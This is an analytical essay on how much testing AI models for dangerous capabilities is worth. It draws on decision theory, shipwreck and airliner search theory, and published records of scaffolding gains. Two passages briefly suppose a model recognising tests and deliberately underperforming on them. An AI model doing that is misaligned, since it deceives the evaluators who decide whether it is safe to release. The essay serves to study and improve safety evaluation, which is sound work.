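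If an elicitation campaign produces no false alarms, the problem arises only when the evaluator's prior favours the fallback. Only null results can then change the decision, and it may take several of them. When the prior is low enough to favour release, a single discovery would change the decision, so even a weak campaign has some value and returns diminish from the start. The one-step rule is therefore most likely to mislead an evaluator who already considers the model too risky to release.

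In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) argues that the non-concavity depends on how economists measure the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the test results are expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful test of each size. Each additional amount of information is then worth no more than the one before, and the first small amount always has some value. If an adversary chose the least useful test of each size, a small amount of information would almost always be worthless.

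His proof relies on mixing tests. Instead of a weak test, the decision-maker can take a small chance of getting a strong one. This provides the same information on average, but the strong test sometimes changes the action. An evaluator can do something similar by concentrating effort. Suppose there are four similar models and enough money for four campaigns. With 10,000 at stake on each model, one campaign per model is worth nothing, while four campaigns on a single model are worth 9.5. With 1,000 at stake on each, the evaluator should spread the campaigns out, because the first campaign on each model is worth 5.8, or 23.2 in total, compared with 9.8 for four campaigns on one model.

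### How effort grows with the stakes

The best number of campaigns went from two to four when the loss from a missed capability rose tenfold. A short derivation shows why it did not rise tenfold as well. After n null results, the remaining expected loss of release is pM(1 − d)ⁿ, measured from the start. The next campaign would remove a fraction d of it and cost about c. Once the evaluator has reached the point where release is the better action, another campaign is worth running as long as

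dpM(1 − d)ⁿ > c

Solving for n gives the best number of campaigns, rounded up to a whole number:

n ≈ ln(dpM / c) / ln(1 / (1 − d))

In the example this is ln(16) / ln(5), or 1.7, which rounds up to 2. With M at 10,000 it is 3.2, which rounds up to 4. M appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold increase in the loss adds ln(10) / ln(5), or about 1.4, campaigns before rounding. Each null result cuts the chance of having missed the capability to a fifth of what it was, so one or two more campaigns are enough to offset a loss ten times as large.

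The formula applies only if the whole plan is better than the immediate fallback, and that condition eventually fails:

| Loss from a missed capability | Best number of campaigns | Total expected loss, including testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 0 (immediate fallback) | 9.8 |

In the last row, the best plan that includes testing is nine campaigns, with a total of 9.87, so the evaluator does slightly better by using the fallback straight away. In this model, the best number of campaigns rises with the loss only up to a point, then drops to zero. The drop happens at a much smaller loss when each campaign is less likely to detect the capability. At a detection probability of 0.3, raising the loss from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the best number of campaigns from six to zero.

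Logarithmic growth also depends on the campaigns being independent. Suppose that no campaign of this kind can ever reveal the capability of one dangerous model in twenty, but that campaigns detect enough of the others to keep a first campaign's overall detection probability at 0.8. With 1,000 at stake, two campaigns are still best. With 10,000 at stake, the undetectable cases alone give release an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10, measured before the first campaign, however many null results the evaluator goes on to collect. This is more than the 9.8 for the fallback, so the best number of campaigns falls from four to none. It would be hard to rule out a 5% share of undetectable cases with the small experiments on planted abilities that researchers have published so far.

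Testing effort grows faster with the stakes in another case that Raiffa and Schlaifer solved. The decision-maker in that case estimates a quantity on a continuous scale from measurements with random errors, and a wrong decision does more harm the further the true value lies from the threshold. When the best sample is large, its size grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, so a tenfold increase in the stakes calls for about 3.2 times as many measurements. Effort grows faster because the true value may be so close to the threshold that even a large sample may not show which side it is on. The example evaluation has no such close values, because the capability is either present or absent. An evaluator who measures how near a model comes to a danger threshold probably has a problem more like the square-root case.

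### How people use the calculation

Health economists use these calculations more than most. A health service considering a new treatment can decide on present evidence or pay for another trial first. To calculate the EVPI, analysts model the costs and benefits of each treatment, with a probability distribution for every uncertain number. They then draw thousands of possible sets of true values from the model. For each draw, they record how good the best treatment would be, and they compare the average with the average result of choosing one treatment for all the draws.

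The EVSI takes more work to calculate, because for each draw the analysts must also simulate the proposed trial's results, update the distributions and choose again. They then multiply the value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the decision. Civil engineers use the same approach to decide whether monitoring a structure is worth the expense.

Raiffa and Schlaifer give an early medical example. A clinic director has an old drug that cures half of patients and a new one that has cured 22 of the 49 who tried it. Having started with no opinion about the new drug, the director now expects it to cure about 45% of patients and, without more testing, would go back to the old one. Trying the new drug on 50 more people first would be expected to result in about 2.5 fewer cures, since the old drug should cure 25 of them and the new one only about 22.5. But the trial might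 show that the new drug is better after all, and the expected benefit of finding out grows with N, the number of later patients whom the choice will affect.

The book gives this benefit as 0.0206N extra cures. That figure cannot be right, because perfect information about the new drug would be worth only about 0.01N. The printed sum multiplies two probabilities by two cure rates but swaps the cure rates. With the rates in the right order, the benefit is about 0.004N. The trial is therefore worth running if the choice will affect more than about 600 later patients, rather than the 110 or so that the printed figure implies. Comparing an EVSI with the EVPI can quickly expose this kind of mistake.

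The corrected result is very sensitive to the prior. Suppose the director still expected a cure rate of 45%, but held that view as firmly as if it rested on twice as much evidence. The benefit of the same trial would fall from 0.004N to about 0.0005N, and the trial would be worthwhile only if the choice affected more than 5,000 patients. This happens because the trial is useful only if it reverses the original choice, and a small change in the director's confidence can greatly change the chance of that.

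Hwang and Won found that the prior could also determine whether a testing rule was useful. Their simulated controller had a faulty program, and several possible corrections fitted its observations. It could act on its current beliefs, pay for a test, or complete the task with a backup that always worked and cost 8. In one recorded decision, the controller would have chosen the backup without a test. A test costing 1 had a 0.278 chance of lowering the expected cost of the task to 3.41; otherwise, the backup would remain the best choice. The test was therefore worth 0.278 × (8 − 3.41), or about 1.28, which was more than it cost, so the controller bought it.

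The researchers then ran 24 simulated devices through a long series of tasks with two priors. One prior gave half the probability to a correction proposed by a language model and divided the rest equally among all the corrections that fitted. With this prior, choosing tests by their expected savings cost 3.33% less than choosing the same number of tests at random. The other prior treated every correction that fitted as equally likely, and with it the same method cost more than buying no tests and learning only from ordinary operation. But a controller that used this second prior and bought no tests had a lower total cost than one that used the first prior and chose its tests by their expected savings. All these results come from one small set of artificial devices.

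Raiffa and Schlaifer were confident that decision-makers could supply good priors. They argued that a responsible decision-maker's judgments usually rest on substantial objective evidence, and that without numbers, decisions under uncertainty remain "essentially arbitrary". The clinic director has at least the results from 49 patients, but an evaluator looking for a capability that nobody has yet seen in any model has much less evidence.

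In the example evaluation, if the losses, cost and detection probability stay the same, an evaluator whose prior probability that the model is dangerous is 0.001 should release it without testing, because even perfect information would be worth only 1. A prior of 0.002 justifies one campaign, 0.02 justifies two and 0.2 justifies four. At 0.9, the evaluator should use the fallback without testing, because the model is so likely to be dangerous that testing has little chance of preventing a needless fallback. Two evaluators who disagree only about the prior could therefore choose opposite actions without running a test that might settle the disagreement.

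## Searches for a lost submarine and two lost airliners

People who search the seabed for wrecks also start from a prior and must decide what a null result means and when to give up. Bayesian search theory is the branch of statistics that deals with these decisions. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who studied submarine hunting for the US Navy during the Second World War, laid its foundations. Lawrence Stone later developed it and applied it to several lost ships and aircraft.

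### A map that changes as the search fails

The searcher divides the seabed into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing the wreck. These probabilities add up to 1, because the wreck must be somewhere. The searcher also needs a detection function, which gives the chance of finding the wreck in a cell, if it is there, for each amount of effort. Koopman's best-known version is

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−z)

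where z is the area that the sensors have swept divided by the area of the cell. The formula describes a search in which the sweeps fall at random, so that some cover the same ground twice and others leave gaps. A searcher who sweeps an area equal to the whole cell finds the wreck 63% of the time, and one who sweeps twice that area finds it 86% of the time. Each further unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining chance of a miss. Independent elicitation campaigns follow the same curve, and a campaign with a detection probability of 0.8 corresponds to a z of about 1.6.

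Suppose that cells A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of containing the wreck. The searcher tries A, with a 0.8 chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, and finds nothing. The chance that the wreck is in A and the search missed it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The weights are now 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives new probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. If all three cells are equally easy to search, the searcher should now move to B. If that search also fails, A could become worth searching again.

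### USS Scorpion

The USS Scorpion, a nuclear submarine, disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968. According to INFORMS (2017), the American society for operations research, John Craven led the analysis for the search. He and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described ways the submarine might have sunk. Henry Richardson had the job of turning these scenarios into a probability map, and Stone flew to the Azores to join the scientists on the search ship Mizar.

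Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the map combined nine scenarios, weighted by credibility. During the search, the analysts repeatedly calculated, for each cell of the map, the chance that the work so far would have found the wreck if it lay there, and they used these figures to update the map. They also averaged the figures, weighting each cell by its prior probability, to get the chance that the whole operation would have succeeded by then, which is the same kind of number as an evaluator's detection probability.

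The Scorpion lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior probability. One success cannot prove that the weights were sound, and successful searches are more likely to become famous. But it shows that experts can produce a useful map for an event that has never happened before by breaking it into scenarios and weighting them.

### Air France 447 and the silent beacons

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. After two years of unsuccessful searches, the French air accident investigation bureau asked Stone and three colleagues to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how they did it.

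The aircraft's last messages showed that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles from its last known position. Within that circle, the analysts combined three probability distributions for where it went down. The first, with a weight of 0.35, spread the probability evenly. The second, with the same weight, was based on nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third, with a weight of 0.3, was based on tracing floating bodies back through the winds and currents to where they might have started drifting. The weights were subjective, and Stone and colleagues argue that they had to be, because nobody could repeat the crash many times and count where the aircraft fell.

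The analysts then updated this prior for four failed searches. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. Such a long failure was so unlikely under the analysts' assumptions that they gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. The failure therefore multiplied the weight of a spot by 0.7 instead of zero, even if an effective search would have been certain to find debris from there.

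Two later searches used sonar to look for wreckage on the seabed. The analysts gave these searches a detection probability of 0.9 in the areas they covered, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. Those detections served as a kind of positive control during the search itself.

In the remaining search, in June and July 2009, searchers listened for the locator beacons attached to the aircraft's two flight recorders. The analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, having learned that manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. They put the chance that a given beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was therefore 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The analysts gave the second possibility three-quarters of the weight,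 which produced an overall detection probability of 0.77.

A place within range of a ship's track therefore kept 0.23 of its earlier weight. Read literally, the paper describes applying this reduction once for every track within range. A spot near two crossing tracks would then keep only about 0.05 of its weight, although dead beacons would have been silent on both passes.

The analysts doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. This restored probability to the area near the last known position, where the ships had listened and heard nothing. A new search began there in 2011 and found the wreck after about a week. Investigators recovered one of the two beacons and connected it to a charged battery, but it gave no signal. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh notes that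 searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out this area because of the earlier search.

Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together than to use two separate maps. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the wreck lies in the area the ships covered in 50, and both beacons are dead in 20. The 50 covered cases include 10 with dead beacons and 40 with working ones. The ships hear the beacons in 36 of those 40 and miss them in 4. If the ships hear nothing, 64 cases remain. The wreck is in the covered area in 14 of them, and 10 of those 14 have dead beacons.

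Listening again with equally good equipment would find the wreck in fewer than 4 of the 14 cases. Sonar with a detection probability of 0.9 would find it in between 12 and 13 of them, because it does not need a working beacon. The silence has also raised the probability that the beacons are dead from 20% to 31%. So a null result is evidence about the search method as well as the wreck, and the searcher can use it to decide whether to repeat the method or change it.

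### MH370 and the decision to give up

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. Satellite data pointed to the southern Indian Ocean, and debris later washed ashore on islands and on the east coast of Africa, but the possible crash area was far larger than the circle around Air France 447. Australia led the search of the seabed. Gartland (2026) reports in *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* that the governments suspended their search on 17 January 2017, after covering 120,000 square kilometres without success. Antena 3's *Acum 12 ani, avionul MH370 a dispărut fără urmă* (2026) adds that an underwater vehicle used in the search could not dive below about 4,000 metres, although some places of interest were much deeper.

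Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched more than 112,000 square kilometres in 2018, using vehicles that could reach depths of 6,000 metres, and found nothing. In 2025 it began searching a new area of 15,000 square kilometres under a "no-find, no-fee" contract, by which Malaysia pays $70 million only if the company finds wreckage. Malaysian investigators said in March 2026 that 28 days of searching had covered about 7,571 square kilometres without a confirmed find, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up empty* (2026). ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026) then reported that Malaysia had extended the contract to June 2027 so that the company could finish the area. In early December 2026, Gartland wrote that the search was due to resume on 6 December.

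Mathematicians had already studied when a searcher should quit. Iida (1984) credits Chew, who published on the subject in 1967, with the first work on it, and Ross with a more general treatment. In the problem set by Ross (1969), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, an object lies in one of several boxes. Searching box i costs cᵢ and finds the object with probability αᵢ if it is there, and pᵢ is the current probability that it is there. If the reward for finding the object is the same in every box, the best strategy at each step is either to search a box with the highest value of

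αᵢpᵢ / cᵢ

or to stop. This ratio is the chance of success per unit of cost. It tells the searcher where to look next, but not whether to look at all. For that, the searcher compares costs with the reward, R, and should stop when no plan for further searching satisfies

chance of success × R > expected cost

As with elicitation campaigns, searchers have to compare cost and reward over whole plans. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, a look costs 10 and always succeeds in the right box, and the reward is 19. One look has an expected reward of 9.5 and costs 10, so on its own it isn't worth taking. But a searcher willing to open both boxes is certain to get the 19 and spends 15 on average, because half the time the first look is enough. A failed first look is still useful because it shows that the object is in the other box.

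Under the no-find, no-fee contract, a failed search costs Malaysia almost nothing in fees, so its government has little reason to stop Ocean Infinity from continuing. KIOS reported that Voice 370, which represents relatives of those aboard, made this argument for an extension. Ocean Infinity still has to weigh the cost. Suppose, as an invented figure, that it thought the remaining area had a one-in-five chance of containing the wreck. The contract would then be worth $14 million to it on average, and finishing the area would make commercial sense only if it cost less than that. The cost includes the income its ships could earn from other work, and in 2026 the company moved its vessel to other contracts before finishing.

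### Elicitation methods as cells

An evaluator can draw a similar map, with elicitation methods in place of areas of seabed. One cell might cover the cases where better prompting would bring out the capability, another the cases that need new scaffolding, and a third the cases that need fine-tuning. The map also needs a cell for the case where the capability is absent, and one for the case where it is present but no known method can elicit it. A campaign that tries all the known methods searches every cell except the last two.

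Suppose that known methods cannot reach a quarter of the hidden cases in the example evaluation, and that each campaign still has a detection probability of 0.8 in the rest. The prior of 0.02 then splits into 0.015 for reachable cases and 0.005 for unreachable ones. The table shows how the illustrative probabilities change.

| State of the model | Before testing | After one null result | After two | After endless null results |
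|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | 0.9800 | 0.9919 | 0.9943 | 0.9949 |
| Present and reachable | 0.0150 | 0.0030 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Present but unreachable | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

Null results nearly eliminate the reachable cases but slightly raise the probability of an unreachable capability. However many campaigns find nothing, the unreachable cases leave release with an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, measured before the first campaign. This is less than the fallback's 9.8, so testing can still justify release. Two campaigns are still the best plan, but testing cost plus expected loss now totals about 7.6, compared with 2.8 when every case was reachable.

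If the loss from a missed capability is 10,000, the remaining expected loss is 50, and no amount of testing with the known methods can justify release. With a quarter of the cases unreachable, the fallback is always the better choice once the loss from a miss exceeds 9.8 / 0.005, or 1,960. Above that limit, an evaluator who wants to release the model needs a different method, better safeguards or independent evidence that the capability is absent.

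Ross's ratio helps with the choice of method. After two null results at the original stakes, repeating the known methods has a 0.8 × 0.0006, or about 0.0005, chance of finding the capability. If a new kind of campaign would find half of the cases the known methods could not reach, its chance is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025, about five times as high. The new method therefore ranks above another repeat unless it costs more than about five times as much.

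The stopping condition is stricter. Since the evaluator would otherwise release the model, finding the capability saves 1,000, and the new campaign is worth about 2.5. It is worth running at a cost of 2 but not 4. Another repeat would cost 1 and is worth only about 0.5. Unlike a searcher at sea, an evaluator who quits must still choose between release and the fallback, and a discovery saves nothing if the evaluator would have chosen the fallback anyway.

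The prior also affects what repeated failure means. With a prior of 0.02, null results shift probability from the reachable cases mostly to "absent". Suppose instead that the evaluator starts with a prior of 0.9, perhaps because every similar model has the capability. If a quarter of the hidden cases are unreachable, even endless null results would leave a 69% chance that the capability is present. The evaluator should then suspect the tests, as Stone and colleagues suspected the six-day search for debris.

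An unreachable case is an extreme form of a correlated miss, in which one cause makes several campaigns fail together. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them could have the same effect as a dead beacon. Researchers can plant abilities in a model to check whether a method works on a known case, much as the oil drums tested the sonar, but nothing else on the seabed could have shown whether the aircraft's own beacons were working.

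### When danger is a matter of degree

The example evaluation treats a capability as either present or absent. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) instead places danger on a continuous scale. The preprint models a set of tests for different levels of danger, and evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level that any test demonstrates. The tests in the model never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

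Test sensitivity, written r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect ability at level y. The estimate comes out at or below y only if all the tests between y and the true level fail to detect anything. The chance of this is

exp(−S)

where S is the total test sensitivity between y and the true level (the integral of r over that range). This is Koopman's formula for the chance of a miss, with sensitivity in place of search effort. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, a model one unit above a danger threshold has a 61% chance of appearing to be below it. For a model four units above, the chance is 14%. Evaluators are therefore most likely to miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold.

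Bova and colleagues judge the quality of testing mainly by its bias and detection lag. Bias is the average gap between the estimated and the true level of danger. With a constant sensitivity of k, it settles at about 1/k, so doubling the sensitivity halves the gap. Detection lag is the number of steps of AI progress between when a model crosses a threshold and when the tests show it. Because of this lag, a developer may already have released the first dangerous model by the time testing reveals the danger in a later one.

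In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as another. The average lag in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps for the stronger set and 1.5 for the weaker, and the weaker set never detects it in just under 10% of cases. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for greater dangers, the weaker set misses the crossing in 40% of cases and the stronger in only about 10%. When the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. The stronger set's greater sensitivity at lower levels then barely helps, just as extra sonar passes over one part of the seabed can't detect a wreck in another.

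If all the tests are above the threshold, evaluators cannot see a model's abilities rising towards it and may have too little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a market in which competition reduces spending on new tests. Early investment reduces the bias at first, but the bias grows suddenly once models outgrow the tests, so a good early record could make evaluators too confident.

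These results come from simulations and worked examples in which Bova and colleagues chose the test sensitivities themselves. They considered real evaluations of scheming and of software and research tasks, and concluded that a test's sensitivity is hard to infer from published results. They also think their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Nobody yet has the numbers to calculate how likely a particular model is to have escaped detection, so the exponential formula is probably most useful for showing where a gap in testing would matter.

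### Where a model differs from a wreck

Air France 447 was certainly on the seabed, so every failed search made other places more likely. A dangerous capability may not exist at all, which makes the evaluator's position easier in one respect, because finding nothing can be the correct result. But the evaluator may never make a discovery that settles the question, as finding the wreck did in 2011, and so may never learn whether the estimated probabilities were any good.

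A wreck also does nothing to avoid detection. The beacons failed because of the crash, so the analysts could use earlier accidents to estimate how likely they were to survive. A model that deliberately underperformed could do so on exactly the tests that evaluators relied on most, which would make past detection rates a poor guide. A model's capabilities can also change after release. Search theory can handle moving objects if the searcher can predict how they move, but evaluators would need to predict how new tools and training will extend those capabilities.

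The map may be the least secure part of the analogy. Air France 447 could have flown only a limited distance, so it had to be inside the circle, and the map needed no cell for "somewhere else". MH370 is closer to the evaluator's problem. Gartland reports that some investigators doubt the satellite data and are not convinced that the aircraft reached the southern Indian Ocean, while others accept the data but disagree about what follows from it. They have proposed several places to search. Nobody has a complete list of elicitation methods for AI, and the example's figure of a quarter for hidden cases outside the list is invented.

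Even so, the Air France analysts could base their prior partly on nine earlier accidents, which helped them judge how far an aircraft might travel after its crew lost control. For an evaluator, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how often, and by how much, earlier testing fell short of the abilities that later work brought out.

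## What unchanged models gained after testing: a source of priors

Parts of such a record already exist, because researchers have often improved an existing model's performance without training a new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gathered published examples in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Ten extra percentage points in mathematics may mean something quite different from ten in general knowledge, so they compared the gains by how much extra training would have had the same effect.

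The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests at more than 20. Toolformer gained almost nothing in translation, although it had a translation tool.

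| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
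| Searching through many attempts, with feedback (the LATS agent) | over 10 on one programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |

Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, says in an article of the same title that some techniques give the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more training, at under 1% of the cost. That percentage excludes human labour and the higher cost of each answer.

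Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. When they repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, they found smaller gains. Their unit also cannot measure the gain from many scaffolds, because there is no plain language model to compare the scaffolded one with. A plain model cannot run code or browse the web, however much training it has had.

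### Two experiments from 2024

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured such gains directly in March 2024. It built a series of agents (models that act repeatedly through tools) and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, computer security, research and reasoning. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 completed 30%.

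METR then kept that version fixed and tried to improve its performance. It improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. Success rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two popular public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

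METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR may have overstated the gains by dropping some types of task on which an earlier agent had never succeeded. But it also had only limited access for fine-tuning and left several obvious techniques untried, which would lead it to understate the gains.

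A much larger gain followed within months. Meta published the benchmark *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) in April, and in June Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, retested models on it with a system called Naptime. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to show how far testers can underestimate a model. The original test gave the model a whole program and required a single answer without any written reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and check its attempts. On tasks about buffer overflows, in which overlong input overwrites nearby memory, GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.71 with one attempt and to 1.00 with ten.

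Extra attempts alone might have raised the score, so Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt 20 times. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20, entirely through partial solutions, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited from Naptime, scoring 0.21 over 20 runs with it and 0.19 over 20 runs of the original prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over 20 attempts, but up to 0.72 after the researchers added a single sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw.

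The same work shows how a faulty test can inflate a gain. On a second set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but some of the programs had an unintended easy way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 runs of the original prompt.

### The same model on two harnesses in 2026

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew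 too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, soon confirmed that the harness could matter this much. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day in September, but they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The runs with the higher scores also cost less.

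TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a similar case, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize sensibly keeps its standard harness simple so that it can rank models fairly, but an evaluator looking for danger needs the higher figure.

TNW also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on that harness came from a new model, so only the further rise from changing Astra's harness is evidence of hidden headroom. The jump from 5% to 30% in METR's experiment doesn't belong in the record either, because OpenAI had finished that fine-tuning before it released the model. Gains from fine-tuning by outsiders should count if users will be able to fine-tune the model or if its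 weights might leak.

### From a record to a probability

To build a prior, an evaluator first chooses a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide the estimate. Each case should be a model that testers examined about as thoroughly as the current model, on similar tasks, and that someone later retested with the same weights. The evaluator then records the size and date of each gain.

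Percentage points are an awkward way to measure gains, because a model at 95% can gain only five more. One alternative is to count how many times the odds of success doubled. The table shows this count for the results above.

| Model and test | Weaker method | Stronger method | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflows, 20 attempts | 19% | 21% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30% | 38% | 0.5 |
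| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected second set, 20 attempts | 32% | 55% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, one attempt | 5% | 71% | 5.5 |

These conversions are rough. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a model needs, and the security scores include partial credit, so neither is strictly a success rate. Counting in doublings also exaggerates changes near 0% and 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.02 to 0.99 on the buffer overflows with 20 attempts, which would count as 12 doublings.

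Six results from such different tests are not a usable reference class, so the rest of the calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer would treat a model as dangerous if it could complete half of a set of hazardous tasks. In testing, the model completes one in nine, or odds of 1 to 8. Its odds would have to double three times to reach the threshold.

For each of ten comparable models, the evaluator finds the best result that anyone obtained in the following year without new weights. The gains, in doublings, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Their average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are both 1. A gain of three doublings is therefore two standard deviations above the average, and if gains follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of one at least that large is 0.023. This is close to the prior of 0.02 in the example evaluation.

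The prior depends strongly on how near the model came to the threshold. A model that completed one task in five would need only two doublings, giving a prior of 0.16, while one that completed one in 17 would need four, giving a prior of about 0.001. An evaluator with such a record can therefore set a separate prior for each model.

But none of the ten gains reached three doublings, so the prior of 0.023 depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. With only ten cases, the average and spread are also uncertain, and allowing for this with a t distribution raises the prior to 0.044. An exponential distribution with the same average gives 0.050. With the example's illustrative losses and costs, either change raises the best number of campaigns from two to three. Adding a single extreme case, GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 5.5 doublings, and refitting the normal distribution raises the prior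 to 0.17, which would justify four campaigns.

The dates matter because more testing can find only what existing methods can reach. Debuggers existed when Meta published its benchmark, and OpenAI's memory features existed when ARC Prize tested Astra, so more effort at the time could have revealed both gains. The research on step-by-step reasoning appeared in 2022, so nobody testing a model in 2020 could have looked it up. If a quarter of the 0.023 came from methods not yet invented, that quarter would belong with the evaluator's unreachable cases, and null results would not reduce it.

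### Why past gains may mislead

Researchers seldom publish a technique that failed. Davidson and colleagues suspect that researchers also choose the tests on which their techniques look best. Suppose researchers had retested 30 models similar to the ten in the invented record, gained nothing and not published the results. A new model would then have only a one-in-four chance of resembling the published ten, and the prior would fall from 0.023 to about 0.006. In the example evaluation, a prior that low would make release better than the fallback even before any testing, though one campaign would still be worth its cost.

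The correction has to count models rather than attempts. An attacker needs only one method that works, so if the 30 failures had all happened on the same ten models, they would not lower the prior at all. For example, METR's two poor public scaffolds show that a careless change can make a model worse, but they don't reduce what GPT-4 could do with the better scaffold.

It is less clear which way the choice of tasks biases the record. Most published gains are on harmless benchmarks, and METR says its tasks did not specifically test dangerous abilities. METR thinks dangerous skills could have more easy gains left, because developers may have put less work into bringing them out than ordinary ones. But real attacks are messier than tests. Glazunov and Brand warned that their isolated problems always contained a flaw and left out the hard work of deciding where to look. Willison's *From Naptime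 to Big Sleep* recounts how a successor to Naptime found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Some of the ability therefore did carry over, but one discovery does not show how much of a benchmark gain survives in real use.

Differences in the first testers' effort are probably the most serious problem. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on the buffer overflows reflects the original test's ban on reasoning as much as it reflects the model. An evaluator who has already given a model tools, memory and room to reason should expect a smaller gain, and METR's small gain may be a better guide. The gain from using more compute with the same method is a separate question.

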